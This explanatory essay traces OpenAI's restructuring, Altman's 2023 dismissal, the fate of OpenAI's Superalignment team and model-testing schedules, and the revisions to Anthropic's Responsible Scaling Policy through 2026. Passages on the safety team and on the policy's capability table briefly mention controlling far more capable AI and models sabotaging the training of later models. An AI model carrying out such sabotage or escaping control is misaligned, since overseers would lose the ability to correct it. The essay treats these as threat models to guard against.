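ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, became very popular, and the company needed far more computing power to run and improve it. Microsoft invested again. The Decoder put Microsoft's total investment since 2019 at more than $13 billion and its reported share of OpenAI's profits at 49 percent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, according to Quartz.

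Press reports at the time said that round gave OpenAI two years to convert to a more ordinary company. Some said investors could ask for their money back if it failed, while others said their investment would turn into debt. The contracts are private, so it is unclear which version is right.

In its next round, in March 2025, OpenAI arranged to raise $40 billion, mostly from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. The deadline was shorter this time, and SoftBank disclosed that it could reduce the funding to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal form by the end of the year.

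In December 2024, OpenAI's board wrote that investors wanted to back the company but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024). According to a second Fortune article (2024), the cap on investors' returns and the unusual structure may have led some potential investors to decline earlier. OpenAI (2024) presented the change to a public benefit corporation as good for the non-profit too, because a successful company would leave it better funded.

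Under this first plan, the non-profit would have received shares but lost oversight of the business. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Former OpenAI employees were among those who signed the open letter against the plan. They appealed to the company's founding purpose of offering an alternative to profit-driven AGI development.

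OpenAI at first proposed that the non-profit give up control, but in May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it announced that the non-profit would keep control. SoftBank and other investors then invested far more than before. Investors evidently needed OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns, but they did not need the non-profit to give up control. They may have accepted its control because they did not expect it to use its power against them.

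### What the charity kept

State attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She reviewed the recapitalization plans for more than a year and hired her own financial adviser. In October 2025, she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conditionally agreed not to object.

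OpenAI then completed its recapitalisation, in which investors and the non-profit exchanged their claims on profits for ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26 percent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

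Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares that could be.

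The Foundation has power over the company regardless of the size of its stake. A special class of shares gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.

The attorneys general also changed the directors' duties. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This protects the company if it delays a dangerous model and a shareholder complains about lost profit. But the rule's effect depends largely on who decides what counts as a safety issue, since directors could treat a release date as either a safety issue or an ordinary business decision.

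The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

The two boards were otherwise almost the same at the closing. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board, including Altman. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid fragmented governance, but it also means that directors who approve a product for the company may later have to judge it for the Foundation. The attorneys general required a second director to leave the company's board within a year, and California required annual training for those who serve on both.

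The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares. Under the memorandum, the attorney general has time and paid experts to review such a change, but doesn't have an automatic veto. The company must also publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use. But changes to the Charter don't require the same notice, so its promise to assist a rival has little protection.

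### Whether the exchange was fair

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the exchange as a way to fund the mission. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation's stake would be worth more as the company succeeded and would pay for the Foundation's philanthropy. He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to making society more resilient to AI. Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the Foundation pledged in March 2026 to give away $1 billion over the following year.

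In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the same exchange was a loss for the charity, which gave up its right to most of the company's future profits for about a quarter of the shares. He conceded that the December 2024 plan would have been much worse.

Whether the non-profit lost money depends on how large OpenAI becomes. In an invented example, investors and employees could together receive at most $500 billion under the old caps, after which everything went to the non-profit. Under the new terms the non-profit gets 26 percent of all payments to owners:

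| Total paid to owners | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

With these numbers, the old terms are better for the non-profit once payments pass about $676 billion. The warrant would increase the non-profit's share if OpenAI did very well, while later funding rounds would dilute it. The real caps are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the true threshold. Still, the charity clearly gave up much of what it would have received from an enormous success in exchange for money that was more certain and available sooner. The cap existed for that case, in which a few investors might otherwise own much of the economy.

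OpenAI could answer that it might never have raised enough to reach such profits with the cap in place. The investors' deadlines support this, since investors would hardly have insisted on conversion if the cap cost them nothing. It is less certain that the mission required OpenAI to raise so much. A smaller organisation could still have studied safety and advised governments. OpenAI's argument depends on its Charter's claim that only a developer at the cutting edge can have enough influence. Karnofsky makes the same argument for a successful, careful AI project.

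Critics also doubt that the Foundation will use the control it kept. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called that control "illusory", and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the company. The board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. The Foundation now also has a financial reason to hesitate, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and stopping an important release could reduce the money it has for curing diseases.

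### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped that case and sued again in federal court that August. He said that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had stolen a charity to which he had given $38 million, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men, unwind the restructuring and have more than $130 billion returned to the non-profit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put the sum at $150 billion.

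OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations carried no commitment that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. They said that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it, and that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm OpenAI had formed with Microsoft, because it had created much value for the non-profit.

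On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland decided after about 90 minutes of deliberation that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct by 2021.

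The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI could keep its new structure because its critics had lost the case most likely to undo it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a second appeal, from xAI, over trade secrets.

### A record round and a postponed listing

With the cap gone, OpenAI could raise much larger sums. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026) describes as a record. The new shares made up about 14 percent of the company. If the Foundation bought none of them and nothing else changed, its stake fell from 26 to about 22 percent but rose in value to about $190 billion.

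In June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, without setting a date. By the end of the month it was leaning towards 2027. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) cites a New York Times report, based on people involved, that Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion and that advisers were worried about the markets. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or possibly sooner if business went very well. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes her as calling a listing "another fundraise".

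In September, Altman gave a different reason for postponing the IPO. He told Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". He said the company had much to do on safety and alignment, and on working with governments and the rest of the industry. These concerns may have been decisive, but OpenAI already had financial reasons to wait, so the postponement is weak evidence that the company gave up money for safety.

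Waiting to list left OpenAI dependent on private investors, who were becoming harder to persuade. In September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered its target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, after technology shares fell and some investors reduced their commitments, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*, which cites the Financial Times. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026) reports that the company had secured $11 billion when the Wall Street Journal looked into the round. On 1 December the round was still incomplete and the listing had moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

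Some investors were waiting to see how Anthropic priced its shares before they committed more to OpenAI. Neither company now limits what a shareholder can earn, so OpenAI has to compete for capital on ordinary terms, which it tried to avoid for its first decade.

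## The dismissal of Sam Altman and the loss of OpenAI's safety team, 2023–2024

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it could do without asking investors or staff. By the following Wednesday he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Six months later, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to keep future AI systems under control.

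### Five days in November

The board had six members at the time. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not work there. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not replaced them, so Sutskever and the three outsiders had a majority.

The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but they gave no examples (O'Brien, 2023). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), three more people left within hours, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

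Murati pressed for Altman's return, and on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign too unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that nobody had clearly explained the dismissal to him. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Late on Sunday he announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and Microsoft offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff.

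On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. The signatories said the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed this in court in 2026 and said he was "not excited" about it, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. The proposal resembled the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a careful rival, but the directors were also looking for someone to run a company whose staff were about to leave.

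The board reached an agreement with Altman late on Tuesday. He and Brockman got their jobs back but did not immediately regain their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up theirs. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The new board would commission an independent review of what had happened. A week later, Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman also said that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

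### Why the board's legal power was not enough

The directors controlled the company that employed OpenAI's researchers, but they could not make the researchers stay. California doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so staff could have started at Microsoft almost immediately. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres OpenAI used. The researchers could have continued much the same work there, and the charity would have had no control over it.

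Microsoft's offer reduced what the directors could achieve by holding out. A charity's board might reasonably let its company collapse to stop dangerous work, but OpenAI's collapse would mostly have moved the work to one of the world's largest corporations. The directors could have kept their legal authority, but few employees would have remained.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture-capital firm, were preparing a tender offer to buy employees' shares. According to press reports, the price valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times as much as in a sale earlier that year. The deal had not closed, and investors were unlikely to pay that price for a company that was losing its leaders and researchers. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead, and OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part.

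Each employee's decision also depended on what colleagues did. If ten people had left, the others would still have owned part of a valuable company. Once several hundred had threatened to leave, anyone who stayed risked holding nearly worthless shares in a company with few staff left. Signing the letter became safer as more people signed, and refusing meant breaking with almost everyone. Since 2019, employees had signed agreements accepting that the mission came first. These agreements made it harder for them to sue over lost money but did not stop them from leaving.

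The signatures do not show how many people signed for money. Microsoft's offer would have protected some of their pay, and many admired Altman or saw no good reason for his removal. Jan Leike, who led safety research with Sutskever, said publicly that the board should resign. Murati had complaints about Altman but wanted him to stay as chief executive. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

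Sutskever's shares were worth about $5 billion by November 2025 and $7 billion by May 2026. He was presumably already a large shareholder in 2023, yet he voted to remove Altman. He told the court that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Its destruction would have cost him a fortune, but it would also have ended a project he had spent eight years on, so his reversal doesn't show which loss mattered more to him.

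The directors made their position worse by acting quickly and explaining little. Sutskever later agreed that the process had seemed rushed. Toner has said they kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he suspected anything. They may have been right, but the secrecy meant that employees and Microsoft learned of the decision before hearing any case for it.

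### Whether the dispute was about safety

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, and Shear said after taking over that they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", as CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She described a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Many people, however, saw the crisis as a fight between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry to sell products.

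The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the promised review. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the previous directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require it. The summary also found that they had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns.

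Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their conclusions. Still, the finding about motive agrees with what the old directors said at the time, and WilmerHale concluded that their public statement had described their reasons accurately.

Later testimony suggests that candour and safety were hard to separate. Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman and compiled it in a 52-page document for the board. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether he had been telling the truth.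 Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board.

Part-time directors know only what managers tell them about how the company tests and releases its models. If they cannot rely on the chief executive's word, they cannot supervise safety, even if they have no objection to any particular product. Toner made this connection in a May 2024 podcast, saying Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

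All this testimony comes from a lawsuit brought by Musk, who is a competitor. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies of their own, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. They spoke under oath, though, and several of them described similar behaviour. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer listed accusations by former colleagues, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not settle who was right about Altman.

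The November crisis showed that the charity's power to dismiss its chief executive depended on the consent of people who had no formal vote. It is poor evidence of what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model, because the directors never said they were doing that. If they had pointed to a particular risk, some employees might have supported them.

### The computing power promised to the safety team

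In July 2023, four months before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI made its largest public commitment to safety research. It set up the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20 percent. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team says it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team had received 5 percent of that amount each year while OpenAI's total compute doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have fallen from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent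 in the fourth.

Kahn's six sources agreed that the team never received close to 20 percent, however that figure was interpreted. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

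Five of the sources said the team's compute shortages grew worse after November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, and he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages went back to the team's beginning. If so, they already existed when Sutskever was still on the board, and the crisis made them worse.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. He also urged the remaining employees to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

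Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more testing of models already in development and less theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. That choice is defensible, since researchers can experiment on current models. But Altman and Brockman did not explain why the team had not received the compute OpenAI had promised.

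Several other safety researchers left around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He later estimated that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and told them they would lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision on shares and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company soon released most former employees from the agreements.

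The threat of staff leaving had opposite results in November and May. In November, nearly all of them threatened to leave together, and OpenAI could not have operated without them. In May, a small group left one by one, and the company could keep selling ChatGPT while others took over their work. The safety researchers had also lost their best chance to bargain, because in November the staff had demanded only Altman's return and a new board, not compute or longer testing.

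If most of OpenAI's employees had believed that a planned release was reckless, they could probably have stopped it by threatening to leave, just as they brought Altman back. Owning shares makes employees less likely to make this threat, because a long delay can lower the shares' value or hold up a sale. But Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his wealth, so owning shares doesn't deter everyone. Holden Karnofsky's advice to hire people who will accept costly decisions is therefore as important as the choice of corporate structure. That attitude may not last, however, if a company grows quickly and pays newcomers mainly in shares.

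### How long OpenAI tests its models

Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike made testing central to OpenAI's safety work, but others were already complaining about how little time it received. OpenAI had spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the main safety tests for GPT-4o, a model that can talk and interpret images, into one week that May. Employees said managers had set the launch date and planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

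OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. An employee involved in the tests told the newspaper that the tests had met the company's requirements but that OpenAI was rethinking how it ran them. Nobody has shown that the short schedule caused testers to miss a dangerous ability. But the episode suggests that they would have found it hard to delay the launch if they had discovered a problem late in the week.

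In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, down from months. Its eight sources included people who had worked on the tests. Some outside testers had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The sources blamed competition and the company's wish to release models quickly.

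OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a shorter testing period isn't necessarily worse. But automated tests are best at finding abilities that testers already know to look for. Specialists need time to try unfamiliar approaches and to check whether extra training would bring out abilities that the ordinary model appears to lack.

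OpenAI has followed a written procedure, the Preparedness Framework, since December 2023. Staff test major new models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon. An internal group of safety specialists reviews the results and advises the company's leadership, which decides whether to release the model. In May 2024, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Altman was one of its first members but left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management.

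A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised the framework so that it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The framework sets no minimum testing time, so managers can still determine how many days testers get by choosing a launch date in advance.

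## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, which earlier OpenAI researchers had founded. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had built GPT-3, the strongest language model of its time. Amodei has said that the group expected models to keep improving as companies made them bigger, and thought that somebody also had to work on making them safe. He says they left to pursue their own vision for a company because it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's, and denies that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

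### The Claude that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research without offering it to the public. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating advanced systems. According to press accounts, it decided not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 and wanted more time for testing. Anthropic's leaders made this choice without being asked to by any regulator or customer.

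OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the time Anthropic began selling access to Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry. Anthropic said the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, so a release would do less to accelerate the field.

Some profiles of Anthropic have said that the delay may have cost it billions of dollars. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows whether Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT or whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve a sudden surge of users. Anthropic probably did not expect to lose that much when it decided to wait, since even OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT as a research preview, was surprised by the demand. Anthropic had also raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, so it could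 pay its staff without customers.

Anthropic still showed restraint by holding back a working product, partly because it feared the excitement a release would cause. But the benefit lasted only until OpenAI released its own product. If releasing Claude earlier would have started the same rush, Anthropic delayed it by about half a year.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a presentation that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion and build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. It expected the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 to be too far ahead for others to catch up. A month earlier, it had said publicly that it did not want to speed up AI progress.

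A company could in principle combine commercial success with caution by building models as good as its rivals' but releasing them slightly later, so that it didn't set the pace. Some people outside Anthropic believed it had promised to do this. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, recalled Amodei giving him the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

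The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 made it hard to go on believing that Anthropic meant to stay behind the frontier. Anthropic reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. It scored about 50 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4, but the difference on a broad test of knowledge was less than half a point. The GPT-4 scores were also a year old, and Anthropic noted that a newer version had done better on some of the tests. Claude 3 had therefore arguably either caught up with the frontier or moved it slightly.

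Anthropic had never published such a promise, and several employees denied that it had broken one. The dispute was about private conversations, which people remembered differently. Amodei has since argued openly for being in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

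One critic who spent years asking Anthropic staff about the alleged promise says almost all of them told him that, whatever anyone had said about the frontier, the company's explicit commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and he should hold Anthropic to that.

### How the pause was supposed to work

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy defined in advance some abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. For each of these capability thresholds, it listed the safeguards Anthropic would need, some to prevent theft of the model's weights and others to stop users from misusing the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the first dangerous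 ones. The policy left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

Staff tested models at set intervals during training, and left a margin so that a model would not cross a threshold between tests. If a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release until they were.

The threat of a pause gave everyone who wanted to launch a model a reason to finish the safeguards. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic to work mainly on the RSP, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Filters to block questions about biological weapons required work from many departments. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling Claude used them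 too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the RSP, but he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trace how it changed between versions of the policy. In 2023, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also urge the US government to act.

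In version 2.0, Anthropic also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic (2026), a running log of changes to the policy, lists several lapses from the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal. In March 2025, with version 2.1, it dropped a promise to work out the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

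Anthropic made its most awkward revision on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Version 2.2 removed the requirement that ASL-3 security protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the access and skill to steal a model. Anthropic had therefore relaxed a standard days before it had to meet it. The company argued that a few dishonest employees added little to the danger of biological weapons, because the threat came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and it may well be right.

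### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole RSP with version 3.0. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 no longer contains that promise. Anthropic also stopped specifying higher safety levels in advance, though it kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in use.

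In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks all frontier companies should do:

| If AI models can... | Anthropic will, on its own | Every frontier company should show that |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model |
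| help expert teams make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | extend those safeguards to more uses and advise governments on detecting such threats | even well-funded attackers are not significantly more likely to succeed |
| sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | publish what its models can do, how they behave and how it monitors them | models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
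| automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams | fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and test its models' behaviour | neither states, nor the company's own staff, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The middle column mostly lists work that Anthropic will do, while the right-hand column describes how safe the result should be. A company can finish all the work and still have a dangerous model. For the most advanced systems, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee a level of safety by itself. The security it recommends for the second and fourth rows is roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which should keep out most state-backed thieves. Under the old policy, Anthropic had said it would reach this level of security alone.

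Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

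One careless rival close behind is enough to free Anthropic from both promises. Anthropic is also free if it doesn't know how careful its rivals are, since both conditions require good evidence. A highly capable model is defined by its ability to automate research, so a model that could help design a new pathogen but not replace researchers wouldn't trigger either promise. Under a third clause, if a competitor invents a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

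Anthropic added two kinds of publication to make up for the withdrawn promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals with dates, and the company will publicly grade its progress. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company estimates the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. Anthropic says it will admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models pose similar risks.

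The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger from other companies' models. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

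### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company could still pause whenever it thought pausing was right. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Trust power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This is the clearest gain in independent oversight since the rewrite. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now meets the threshold only if it can replace the kind of scarce specialist that such a weapons project would otherwise need to recruit.

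In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations above. Under the policy's new definition of a highly capable model, Anthropic's models must either be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly have doubled the pace of AI progress. If capability would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

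Under the second test, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it observed before AI contributed much to research. The test would not be met if AI were doing much of the research but the pace stayed level because other sources of improvement had run out. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The two promises to delay depend on this definition.

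The same version restricts who can read a full Risk Report. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised it to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited copy to the rest, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. In exchange, Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed something from the public version.

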